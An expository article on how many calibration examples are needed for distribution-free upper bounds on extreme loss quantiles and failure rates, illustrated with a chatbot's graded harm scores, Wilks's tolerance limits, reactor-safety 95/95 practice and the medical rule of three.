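# Calibration set sizes for distribution-free bounds on extreme loss quantiles

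## Calibration sets, loss quantiles and bounds that assume no distribution

A calibration set is a sample of labelled examples, kept out of training, on which an evaluator measures how badly a finished system performs. The evaluator uses these measurements to bound the system's errors on new cases, for example to state that the average error will stay under some figure, or that 99 cases in 100 will be no worse than some figure. Some statistical methods give bounds that hold whatever the distribution of the errors, and researchers now apply them to AI systems, including chatbots. A modest sample is enough to bound an average, because every example contributes to it. A bound on the worst cases needs more examples, because it rests on the few bad ones, and their number depends on the size of the set and on how rare the cases in question are.

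### A chatbot and 1,000 graded answers

An evaluator is testing a chatbot whose model, system prompt and settings are final. The evaluator picks 1,000 questions at random from the traffic the chatbot serves, collects one answer to each, and has human graders score the answers for harm from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). The harm score is the *loss*, a number for a single case, where higher is worse. The scored answers are the calibration set, and its size, n, is 1,000.

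Current research also uses human ratings as the loss. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the human rating of an answer as the truth and an automatic toxicity score as a cheap substitute, and it counts a refusal to answer as a loss of zero. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) follows the same convention, with both scores between 0 and 1. Human grading also keeps n small. Chen and colleagues point out that human annotation is costly, which is why automatic scorers exist.

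If the chatbot answered every question in its traffic and the graders scored every answer, the shares of answers at each level of harm would make up the *loss distribution*. F(x) is the share that score x or lower. F reflects both the variety of questions and the chatbot's varying answers to the same question, and Chen and colleagues also include the graders' inconsistency. The evaluator doesn't know F and has only 1,000 draws from it.

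### The quantile and the average beyond it

The *loss quantile* at *tail level* β is the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least β. At β = 0.99 it is the harm score that 99% of answers do not exceed. The remaining share, ε = 1 − β, is the *tail fraction*, here 1%, and an answer that scores above the quantile is an *exceedance*. The loss quantile is called value-at-risk (VaR) in finance and in much of the machine-learning literature.

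To estimate the quantile, the evaluator sorts the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest. The k-th smallest is the k-th *order statistic*, written X(k), so X(1) is the mildest score and X(1000) is the worst. The natural estimate of the 0.99 quantile is X(990). In an invented example, X(990) is 0.62 and the ten scores above it are 0.63, 0.64, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.97.

Their average, about 0.76, estimates a different quantity, the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. Formally, CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels from β up to 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the name in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, where they use CVaR to manage investment portfolios. Some authors call it expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the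 two are the same.

If the graders had given all ten of those worst answers a 1, X(990) would still be 0.62, while the average beyond it would jump from 0.76 to 1. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR for this reason, since a quantile often understates the risk in the tail. But the insensitivity of the quantile has its uses. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, observe that VaR estimates are statistically more stable because they disregard a part of the distribution for which only poor estimates are available. CVaR depends on exactly that part. An evaluator with few bad examples therefore has more trouble with CVaR than with the quantile, even though CVaR is the more informative number. (CVaR is never smaller than the quantile at the same level, so a ceiling on CVaR is a ceiling on both.)

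Graders often score in steps, so many answers tie, which complicates averaging the worst scores. Suppose seven answers score above 0.6 and twelve score exactly 0.6. The estimated 0.99 quantile is then 0.6, and the worst 1% should be ten answers, but seven lie above the quantile and nineteen lie at or above it. Sarykalin and colleagues define CVaR so that it splits the tied group, averaging the seven with three of the twelve. Without this rule, a small change in β could make the reported average jump.

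The symbol α means different things in different papers, which makes their results easy to misread. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the tail level β. Acerbi and Tasche use it for the tail fraction, as does *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025), so their VaR at level 0.01 is the 0.99 quantile. Chen and colleagues use α for the limit that the risk must stay below.

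### Two probabilities

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, a method for choosing a chatbot's instructions, describe an organisation that requires, with 95% likelihood, that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. There are two percentages in that sentence and they concern different things. The 92.5% is β, a share of future answers. The 95% is the *confidence*, 1 − δ, and it is a probability over the draw of the calibration set. (That δ is also 0.05, like the toxicity limit, is a coincidence.)

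If a hundred groups each evaluate the chatbot of the running example on their own 1,000 fresh answers, each can publish a claim of the form "at least 99% of this chatbot's answers score u or lower". The true 0.99 quantile is a fixed but unknown number, say 0.65. Because the groups drew different answers, they publish different values of u. A claim with a u of 0.70 is true, and one with a u of 0.60 is false. If all the groups use a method with 95% confidence, then on average at least 95 of the hundred claims are true.

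A user who receives an answer scoring 0.9 has not refuted the group that published a bound of 0.70, since that bound allows one answer in a hundred to score higher. The group that published 0.60 made a false claim because its draw was unusually mild, which it could not have detected from its own 1,000 answers. Covering a larger share of future traffic, as with β = 0.99, does not make up for low confidence, and high confidence does not make up for covering a smaller share.

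X(990) does badly by this standard. It is a point estimate of the 0.99 quantile, and if the loss distribution is continuous, it falls below the true quantile in about 58% of draws. A valid bound must use a higher order statistic. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which takes the lowest order statistic that is at or above the desired quantile with the required probability.

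Statisticians have made claims with this double structure since the 1940s, about what they call tolerance regions. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a region that contains 90% of future test points with probability 99%. ISO's industrial standard, *Statistical interpretation of data determination of statistical tolerance intervals*, deals with intervals that cover a specified proportion of a population at a specified confidence level. In finance, "confidence level" can mean the level of the VaR itself, as it does in Sarykalin and colleagues, so a "99% confidence VaR" in a risk manager's report normally refers to β and gives no guarantee about sampling error.

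Conformal prediction is another source of confusion, and a more likely one for readers from machine learning. It is a family of methods that turn a model's guess into a set of plausible answers, guaranteed to contain the right one, for instance, 90% of the time. That 90% is an average over both the calibration draw and the future case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that with 1,000 calibration examples, the share of future cases that a particular calibration run covers typically lands between 88% and 92%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects this spread to the tolerance regions that Wilks described in 1941. The two-probability form is the right one for a claim about one chatbot and one calibration set, because an average over all the sets an evaluator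 might have drawn can hide low coverage from the one actually drawn.

### What "distribution-free" takes for granted

A bound is *distribution-free* when it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every loss distribution F, even if harm scores cluster at zero, have two peaks or include an extreme value once in ten thousand answers. The ISO standard's distribution-free method requires F to be continuous, but graded scores are discrete. An upper bound on a quantile is still valid, because ties can raise its confidence but never lower it.

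The method also does not require the chatbot to be good. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes a similar point about prediction sets. If a model fits badly, its sets are large and possibly infinite, but the guarantee still holds. Likewise, a harmful chatbot gets a high bound, which is what the evaluator would want.

The bounds still depend on a strong assumption about sampling, that the calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will face in use. Zollo and colleagues call this a foundational requirement of the whole field, and *LOCUS* (2026), a recent method for flagging risky predictions, makes the same assumption. Conformal prediction needs only the slightly weaker condition that the order of the examples carries no information. If the evaluator had collected the 1,000 questions from testers who were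 trying to provoke harm, the bound would be valid for a population of such testers but would guarantee nothing about ordinary users. Repeated questions or several answers from one conversation are a less obvious violation. They break independence, so the set is worth fewer than 1,000 independent examples. Bates and colleagues note that the training data can come from anywhere, because only the calibration data and the future cases have to match.

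The system must also be fixed before calibration starts. Zollo and colleagues allow for a model that the evaluator can reach only through a company's interface, provided the company does not change it unannounced. The requirement also applies to the evaluator's own choices. The organisation in their example has 25 candidate prompts, and if it scored all of them on the same 1,000 questions and kept the one with the lowest bound, that bound would be low partly because of luck. To correct for this, Snell and colleagues divide δ among the candidates, so that each of the 25 gets a bound at δ = 0.002 instead of 0.05, which makes the bounds higher.

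The guarantee must also hold at the actual n. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that their method gives finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem behind their main procedure applies in the limit as n goes to infinity and uses a normal approximation for the estimated risk. That approximation may well be good with 1,000 examples and a risk measure that uses all of them, but this is much less clear in the far tail.

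### One answer in a thousand

Of the evaluator's 1,000 answers, about 100 should lie beyond the quantile at β = 0.9, about ten at β = 0.99 and one at β = 0.999.

The average number of answers in the tail, nε, is the *expected tail count*, and it matters more than n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, but they base that figure on an example at the 90% level, where the tail holds about 100 points, so the advice does not carry over to a tail that holds only one.

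Suppose the hundred groups now turn to the 0.999 quantile, again with 1,000 fresh answers each. If the loss distribution is continuous, a group has one answer beyond the true quantile on average, but the number varies between groups roughly as follows.

| Answers beyond the 0.999 quantile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups out of 100 | 37 | 37 | 18 | 8 |

The 37 groups in the left-hand column have no answers in the tail, so their worst score, X(1000), is lower than the true quantile, and they can't detect this from their own data. Groups with one answer in the tail have evidence that such answers occur but almost nothing about how bad they get. The problem is worse for CVaR. The estimate at β = 0.999 is a single score, and the variance formula that Chen and colleagues give for CVaR first replaces every loss below the estimated quantile with the quantile itself, which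 here leaves 999 identical numbers and one different one.

Harms rarer than this are a practical concern. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with harmful outputs that have a probability of around one in 10,000 for a given query. At that rate, 1,000 outputs sampled directly from the model would include no harmful ones about nine times in ten, and the paper's method samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model instead.

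At the 0.999 quantile, X(1000) is the highest bound available from the sorted list, and it is too low for 37 groups in a hundred, while 95% confidence allows only five. A group that wants 95% confidence and assumes nothing about F can only use 1, the top of the harm scale, as its bound. This is a *trivial bound* because it holds for every chatbot, however harmful. To get a better bound, the group needs a larger calibration set, and the minimum size depends only on β and δ.

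## The smallest calibration set that can bound a given loss quantile

The standard bound on the β quantile is the lowest order statistic, X(k), that falls below the true quantile with probability at most δ over draws of the calibration set. The choice of k depends on β, δ and the calibration set size n. If n is too small, even the highest loss in the set falls below the true quantile with probability greater than δ.

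### How often X(k) falls short

Let q be the true β quantile. X(k) is below q exactly when at least k of the n losses are below q, which means that at most n − k are greater than or equal to q. The evaluator can work out how likely this is without knowing q.

Any single loss reaches q with probability at least ε. By definition q is the smallest loss at which F is at least β, so no more than a share β of cases can lie strictly below it, and at least ε must lie at q or above. If the loss distribution is continuous, the probability is exactly ε. Because the calibration losses are independent, the number that reach q behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The chance of n − k heads or fewer is a binomial sum:

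P(X(k) < q) = sum of C(n, j) · ε^j · β^(n − j) over j = 0, 1, …, n − k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. When several answers tie at q, the coin lands heads with probability greater than ε, and the true probability is at most this sum. This follows because the chance of getting at most a given number of heads falls as the coin becomes more likely to land heads, which Scholz (2007) proves by differentiation in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*.

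The bound is distribution-free because the right-hand side does not contain F. The evaluator can find k, the smallest value that brings the sum to δ or below, before the graders score any answers. The sum gives the following values for the chatbot with 1,000 graded answers and β = 0.99, shown with the invented scores from earlier.

| Order statistic | Harm score | Chance of falling below the true 0.99 quantile |
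|---|---|---|
| X(990) | 0.62 | 58% |
| X(993) | 0.66 | 22% |
| X(994) | 0.69 | 13% |
| X(995) | 0.71 | 6.6% |
| X(996) | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| X(997) | 0.78 | 1.0% |
| X(998) | 0.83 | 0.3% |

At 95% confidence the bound is X(996), so the evaluator can claim that at least 99% of the chatbot's answers score 0.74 or lower. At 99% confidence, X(997) has a 1.007% chance of falling short, slightly more than the 1% allowed, so the bound rises to 0.83.

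The Beta distribution gives a shortcut for finding the highest tail level that X(k) can bound. For continuous losses, F(X(k)) is the share of future cases that X(k) covers. Across calibration draws, it has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Snell and colleagues build their bounds on this fact. The 5% point of that distribution is the highest tail level that X(k) can bound with 95% confidence, and Scholz gives one-line commands for computing it in Excel and R. For X(996) out of 1,000 it is about 0.9909, so the ceiling of 0.74 covers slightly more than the evaluator asked for.

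### When even the highest loss is too low

Raising k lowers the chance that the kth smallest loss is below q, but k cannot exceed n. At k = n, only the j = 0 term of the sum remains, and it equals β^n. The highest loss is below q only if all n losses are, and for continuous losses each one is below q with probability β.

If β^n is more than δ, no order statistic is high enough. The calibration set has to satisfy β^n ≤ δ, and taking logarithms (both are negative, so the inequality turns round) gives

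n ≥ ln δ / ln β

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the feasibility limit.

| Tail level β | Tail fraction ε | Smallest n, 95% confidence | Smallest n, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each extra nine in β multiplies the required number of examples by about ten, while going from 95% to 99% confidence multiplies it by only 1.54, whatever the tail level. For the 0.99 quantile, 99% confidence takes 459 examples, 160 more than the minimum at 95%. How to balance confidence against tail level is a matter of judgement. Scholz, who works on rare accidents and defects, remarks that as far as he knows the research literature had not addressed how to reconcile the risk of a bad event with the risk of having bounded it wrongly.

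The minimum set sizes are easier to remember as expected tail counts. At 95% confidence, the expected count is about three in every row. For example, 299 × 0.01 = 2.99 and 2,995 × 0.001 = 2.995. When three tail cases are expected, the chance of drawing none is about e^−3, or 5%. At 99% confidence, the expected count is about 4.6.

An evaluator with a fixed n can solve the same inequality for β, which gives δ^(1/n) as the highest tail level they can bound. At 95% confidence, this is 0.9705 for 100 examples, 0.9970 for 1,000 and 0.9997 for 10,000. A group with 1,000 graded answers that wants to bound the 0.999 quantile needs 1,995 more.

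With the smallest possible calibration set, the bound is the highest loss in the set. An evaluator with exactly 299 examples can't set that loss aside, even if it looks like a grader's mistake. Using the second-highest loss as the bound on the 0.99 quantile requires 473 examples.

### Wilks's tolerance limits and the 59 runs

Nuclear engineers know the 59 in the table well, and it goes back to a question from the telephone industry. According to Mosteller's biography, *Wilks, S. S.*, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to give guarantees about mass-produced parts. Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton, answered by using the smallest and largest measurements in a sample, which support a confidence statement about the share of the whole population that lies between them. He called these two measurements tolerance limits, after the tolerances that engineers specify for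 parts. The title of his 1941 paper, *Determination of sample sizes for setting tolerance limits*, is close to the question in this section.

Mosteller gives an example with ten measurements from a continuous population. The probability that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and largest measurements is 0.62. The probability that at least 80% lies below the largest is higher, 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. The ten sorted measurements divide the population into eleven blocks, which hold equal shares on average. The interval from smallest to largest leaves out the block at each end, while an upper bound alone leaves out only the top one.

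*Order statistics*, a survey by Wilks (1948), cites an extension of the method by Abraham Wald and a formula for sample sizes by Henry Scheffé and John Tukey. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) gives graphs for samples of up to 500 and for up to 100 excluded blocks, at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. Murphy's equation is the binomial sum above in another notation, with n − k + 1 as the number of blocks beyond the ceiling X(k).

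The nuclear industry took up the method much later. The American regulation 10 CFR 50.46 sets the criteria for cooling a reactor core in an accident. After its revision in 1988, a company could use a "best estimate" simulation in its safety case, provided it added the uncertainty to the result before comparing the total with the criteria (Joucla and Probst, 2006, *Rank statistics and bootstrap*). Most of that uncertainty comes from inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the state of the reactor when the accident begins. Engineers therefore draw the inputs at random, run the simulation and record the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. A common criterion is that this temperature must stay under 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence of at least 95%.

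A simulation of this kind is so complex that running it often enough to map the whole distribution has been impractical. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a conference paper on reactor safety methods, analysts turned to order statistics after Guba and colleagues published a general framework for applying Wilks's theorem, and Westinghouse uses the theorem in its ASTRUM evaluation method. The engineers run the code 59 times, and if the hottest run stays under the limit, they have met the "95/95" standard. The number of runs, n, depends only on β and δ, not on how many inputs are uncertain. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) call order-statistics methods the most common way to set such limits. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes their popularity to their simplicity and good fit with existing regulation.

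Some engineers think that 59 runs give needlessly high limits. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the formula on a normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and the 59-run limit came out at 2.313, about 41% too high. The limit is still valid, but it is loose because it uses the fewest runs possible and assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. The engineers also have an advantage over people who evaluate chatbots. Their runs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, because they draw their inputs by computer from distributions they specified themselves.

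### Why a better method cannot lower the limit

Methods that go beyond order statistics, such as using the spacing of the scores or fitting a curve to them, can't get a useful bound from fewer examples either. The proof uses two hypothetical chatbots.

The mild chatbot's answers never score above 0.6. The erratic chatbot behaves the same way, except that a random 0.11% of its answers are terrible and score 1. Because this share exceeds 0.1%, its 0.999 quantile is 1. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the erratic chatbot has about a one in three chance (0.9989^1000) of containing no terrible answers, and the scores in such a sample have exactly the same distribution as 1,000 scores from the mild chatbot.

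No method with 95% confidence can always give the mild chatbot a bound below 1 from 1,000 answers. A method that did would also give a bound below 1 to the 33 or so groups that drew a clean sample from the erratic chatbot. All their claims would be false, and 95% confidence allows only five false claims in a hundred.

The general version has the same steps. Take any n for which β^n is greater than δ, and choose a share p slightly larger than ε, close enough that (1 − p)^n is still greater than δ. Then take any loss distribution and move a randomly chosen share p of its cases to a loss L, as large as the scale allows. Fewer than a share β of cases now lie below L, so the β quantile is L. (With p equal to ε, the quantile could stay where it was.) A sample of n misses every moved case with probability (1 − p)^n, which exceeds δ, and such a sample has the same distribution as one from the original.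 If the method always gave a bound below L on the original distribution, it would therefore fail on the altered one more often than δ allows. If losses have no maximum, L can be any number, so the method's bounds cannot always stay below any fixed finite value. If losses have a maximum B, the method must sometimes give B, the trivial bound.

A randomized method can sometimes give a bound below the top of the scale from a smaller calibration set. Suppose a hundred groups each want to bound the 0.999 quantile from 1,000 answers, and a lottery picks 13 of them to report their largest loss, X(1000), while the other 87 report 1, the top of the scale. For a continuous loss distribution, X(1000) is too low with probability 0.37, so on average about five of the hundred bounds are false, and the scheme has 95% confidence. The proof also shows that no valid method can give a bound below 1 for more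 than a share δ/β^n of clean samples, here 13.6%. But each of the 13 winners has a 37% chance of reporting a false bound, so no evaluator would want to publish a bound obtained this way.

The DKW inequality, which describes how far a sample's distribution is likely to stray from the true one, has the same margin of error at every quantile, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and this is too wide for the far tail. At β = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the inequality gives only the trivial bound until n reaches 14,979, whereas the highest calibration loss is a valid bound from n = 299. Snell and colleagues compared several methods on MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which a model has to identify the objects, using 1,000 random trials and δ = 0.05. For a single loss quantile, the average guarantee was 0.166 with order statistics, 0.179 with the Berk-Jones method, which bounds all the quantiles at once, and 0.287 with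 DKW.

### What an evaluator would have to give up

An evaluator who has fewer examples than the limit must drop one of the premises of the proof.

One premise of the proof is that any loss distribution is possible. The erratic chatbot's harm jumps from 0.6 to 1, so an evaluator willing to assume that tails worsen gradually can rule it out. The assumption has to restrict the shape of the tail. Assuming only that the distribution is continuous isn't enough, because the proof works equally well if a narrow hump of scores just below 1 replaces the spike at 1.

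The proof also assumes random sampling, in which terrible answers appear at their natural rate of 0.11%. If the evaluator can draw them more often than users meet them, and knows by how much, a sample with no terrible answers becomes unlikely and the two chatbots are easier to tell apart. The proof assumes independent draws as well, but dropping that assumption only makes the chatbots harder to tell apart.

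The minimum sample size also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing except the n losses. If a filter provably blocked every answer that scores above 0.8, the top of the scale would be 0.8 and the trivial bound would be useful. Knowing only that scores stop at 1 does not reduce the number of examples required. Bounding the 0.999 quantile takes the same 2,995 examples whether the model is bad or has never produced a harmful answer in testing.

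The evaluator can also accept a weaker guarantee by lowering β or the confidence level. With 1,000 examples, the highest loss bounds the 0.999 quantile with 63% confidence. The remaining option is to guarantee a different property, as conformal prediction does.

### 99 examples or 299

The conformal guarantee concerns the loss on one new answer, given a group's n calibration losses. All n + 1 losses are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds all the others with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if there are ties, so it is at or below the largest calibration loss, X(n), with probability at least n/(n + 1). This bound reaches β once n is at least 1/ε − 1, which is 99 examples at β = 0.99 and 999 at β = 0.999.

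With fewer than 99 calibration examples, the conformal bound on the 0.99 loss quantile is infinite. The bound is X(k), the kth smallest calibration loss, where k is (n + 1)β rounded up. With 98 examples and β = 0.99, (n + 1)β is 98.01, so k is 99, but there are only 98 losses. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes the convention of adding a point at infinity to the calibration losses before taking the quantile, which makes the bound infinite here. A new loss exceeds all 98 calibration losses with probability 1/99, slightly more than the 1% allowed, so X(98) is too low, and without assumptions no finite number above it would be safe for every distribution. (On the harm scale, the bound would be 1.) Pasche and colleagues add that slightly above the minimum size, the bound is finite but can still vary enormously from one calibration set to the next.

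The guarantee from 99 examples is *marginal*, meaning that it averages over calibration draws. If a hundred groups each draw 99 answers and publish their highest score as a ceiling, then for continuous losses about 37 of the ceilings are below the true 0.99 quantile, since 0.99^99 is about 0.37. On average, about 2% of future answers score above the ceiling in those 37 groups and about 0.4% in the other 63, which gives the guaranteed 1% across all hundred.

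Scholz gets the same number from engineering practice. To avoid estimating the failure rate as zero after n trials without a failure, some engineers pretend that the next trial will fail and estimate the rate as 1/(n + 1). Scholz calculates that this estimate, used as an upper confidence bound, has a confidence level of only about 63.21% when n is large.

The sizes 99 and 299 differ by a factor of about three because they allow different chances of an empty tail. At 99, the conformal limit, the expected tail count is about one, and the tail is empty with probability about e^−1, or 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes an expected tail count of three. The factor is ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

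Recent work on bounding losses often uses the marginal form of the guarantee. *LOCUS* guarantees that the loss on a new case stays within its bound with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the tail fraction. If there are no ties, the probability exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), where n counts only the calibration examples not used to fit the method's model of the loss. This probability is an average over calibration draws, so for an organisation that recalibrates every week on fresh examples, it describes the organisation's record over many weeks.

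Pasche and colleagues prove a rule for turning a high-probability bound into a marginal one. If a ceiling covers 99% of cases with 95% confidence, it covers a new case with probability at least 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%. They use the rule because their ceilings come from a fitted model of the tail, which has no marginal guarantee. For order statistics, the rule takes more examples than the ranking argument. If coverage and confidence are set equal, as they suggest, both must be about 99.5% to give a marginal guarantee of 99%. That takes 1,054 examples, while 99 are enough for the ranking argument.

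## What a test with no failures proves: the rule of three

For many decisions the evaluator only needs to know how often the chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, not its exact harm scores. Before the test, the evaluator picks a harm threshold t, such as 0.8, and counts every answer that scores above t as a failure. Even if none of the n test answers fails, the chatbot may still fail in use, and how high its failure rate could plausibly be depends on n.

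### The exact bound and the shortcut

Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate, the share of all its answers that would score above t. A random answer passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent answers all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p rises. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean test has probability exactly δ:

(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

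If the true failure rate is above 1 − δ^(1/n), the probability of a clean test, one with no failures in n answers, is below δ. An evaluator who claims after every clean test that the failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n) is therefore wrong in at most a fraction δ of tests. With 300 clean answers and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.994%.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which rounds to 3, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6.

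| Clean examples n | Exact bound, 95% | 3/n | Exact bound, 99% | 4.6/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 14.23% | 15.33% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1.523% | 1.533% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.1534% | 0.1533% |

At 95% confidence, 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it errs on the safe side. The excess is about 5% of the bound at n = 30 and 0.6% at n = 300. At 99% confidence, the rule rounds 4.605 down to 4.6, so above about 2,050 examples 4.6/n is too low by up to 0.1% of the bound. Software can cause a bigger discrepancy because many programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. After 300 answers with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%, compared with 1% from 3/n.

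### Where the rule comes from

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known with a 1983 article in a medical journal, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) repeat in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, include a surgeon's perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and lists its origin as unknown. According to the guide, drug companies must apply the rule to side effects that no trial participant experienced.

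Doctors needed a special rule because the usual textbook interval fails when a trial has no events. That interval is the observed rate r plus or minus a margin proportional to √(r(1 − r)/n). With no events, r and the margin are both zero, so a single clean trial would seem to prove perfect safety. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns emergency doctors that the common approximate methods can't be applied in this case. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among popular methods that don't use a prior, only the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit gives the rule.

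Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery. They collected published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. In their view, recommending a technique based on one such small series is premature or even irresponsible.

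*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) reviews the derivation, examines how well the rule holds in small samples, where its error is largest, and proposes alternatives. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) contains two letters to the same journal. In one, Browne calculates that 3/n is 7.8% too high at n = 20. He prefers 3/(n + 1.7), which is closer but usually falls slightly below the exact bound. His letter gives the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which Winkler and his co-authors correct to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) in their reply. For 300 trials with no failures, the wrong formula gives 0.017% instead of 0.994%.

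### The same claim as a quantile bound

A bound on the failure rate is also a bound on a loss quantile. Suppose at most 1% of the chatbot's answers score above 0.8. Then F(0.8) is at least 0.99, so the 0.99 quantile, which is the smallest loss at which F reaches 0.99, is at most 0.8. Conversely, if the 0.99 quantile is at most 0.8, then F(0.8) is at least 0.99 because F never decreases, so at most 1% of answers score above 0.8. In general, with β = 1 − ε, at most a share ε of cases exceed t if and only if the β quantile is at most t.

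The equivalence requires counting a score of exactly t as a pass. If 95% of a chatbot's answers score 0 and the other 5% score exactly 0.8, the 0.99 quantile of its scores is 0.8. Counting 0.8 as a failure would give a failure rate of 5%.

A threshold fixed beforehand and the highest calibration loss both require at least 299 examples because either bound can be too low only if all n losses are below the true quantile q, which has probability at most β^n. With a fixed threshold t, the evaluator makes a false claim when q is above t but all n answers score t or lower, and therefore below q.

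After a test with no failures, the evaluator can also lower the threshold to the worst score observed without losing confidence. If none of 299 answers scores above 0.8 and the worst scores 0.74, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of answers score above 0.74. This works because q is at most X(n) with 95% confidence, and whenever it is, the claim holds for every threshold from X(n) upwards.

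### Three over n is a ceiling, and only for one honest test

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described a contrast agent, injected to make scans clearer, that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Suppose a new agent causes no such reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts its risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The 1.8% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it is high because the sample is small. The new agent could be much safer than the old one, or just as risky, since an agent with the old risk would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The evaluators would need 1,996 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's rate.

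In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson offer 2/(5n) as a single best guess of an event's probability after n trials without one. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no such death in 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. That conclusion is too generous, because a hospital that had changed nothing would see no avoidable deaths in 50 patients about 61% of the time.

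Using the ceiling as an estimate in a further calculation can also make the result less cautious. Winkler and his co-authors took up the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her parents needed the probability that she was ill, which depends on how often the test gives false alarms. Winkler and his co-authors got 1.8% with a false-alarm rate of 3/13,000, and 5.3% with their best estimate of 1 in 14,000. The high ceiling made the illness look less likely than it was.

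The 95% is a property of the test procedure, not the probability that this chatbot is within the bound. If an organisation tests a hundred chatbots that all fail slightly more than 1% of the time, with 299 answers each, about five will show no failures and pass, and all five certificates will be false. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* makes this mistake. It applies the 95% to a hundred studies that found no cases, and infers that 95 of them would have at most three. But the 95% refers to all the studies that researchers might run, including those that find cases. More than forty years after his own article, Hanley (2026) reports in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* that users often misread confidence intervals despite all the warnings, and partly blames how statisticians teach these intervals.

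A related mistake is to expect at most three failures in the next test of the same size. The bound of three applies to the average number of failures over many such tests, and a single test can have more. Suppose two large tests of equal size on the same chatbot produce four failures between them. Each failure is equally likely to occur in either test, so the chance that the first test has none and the second has all four is 1/16 (6.25%). With five failures, it is 1/32 (about 3%). So a limit of three on the next test falls a little short of 95% confidence, and four is enough. Tuyl and colleagues put the confidence for three at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose.

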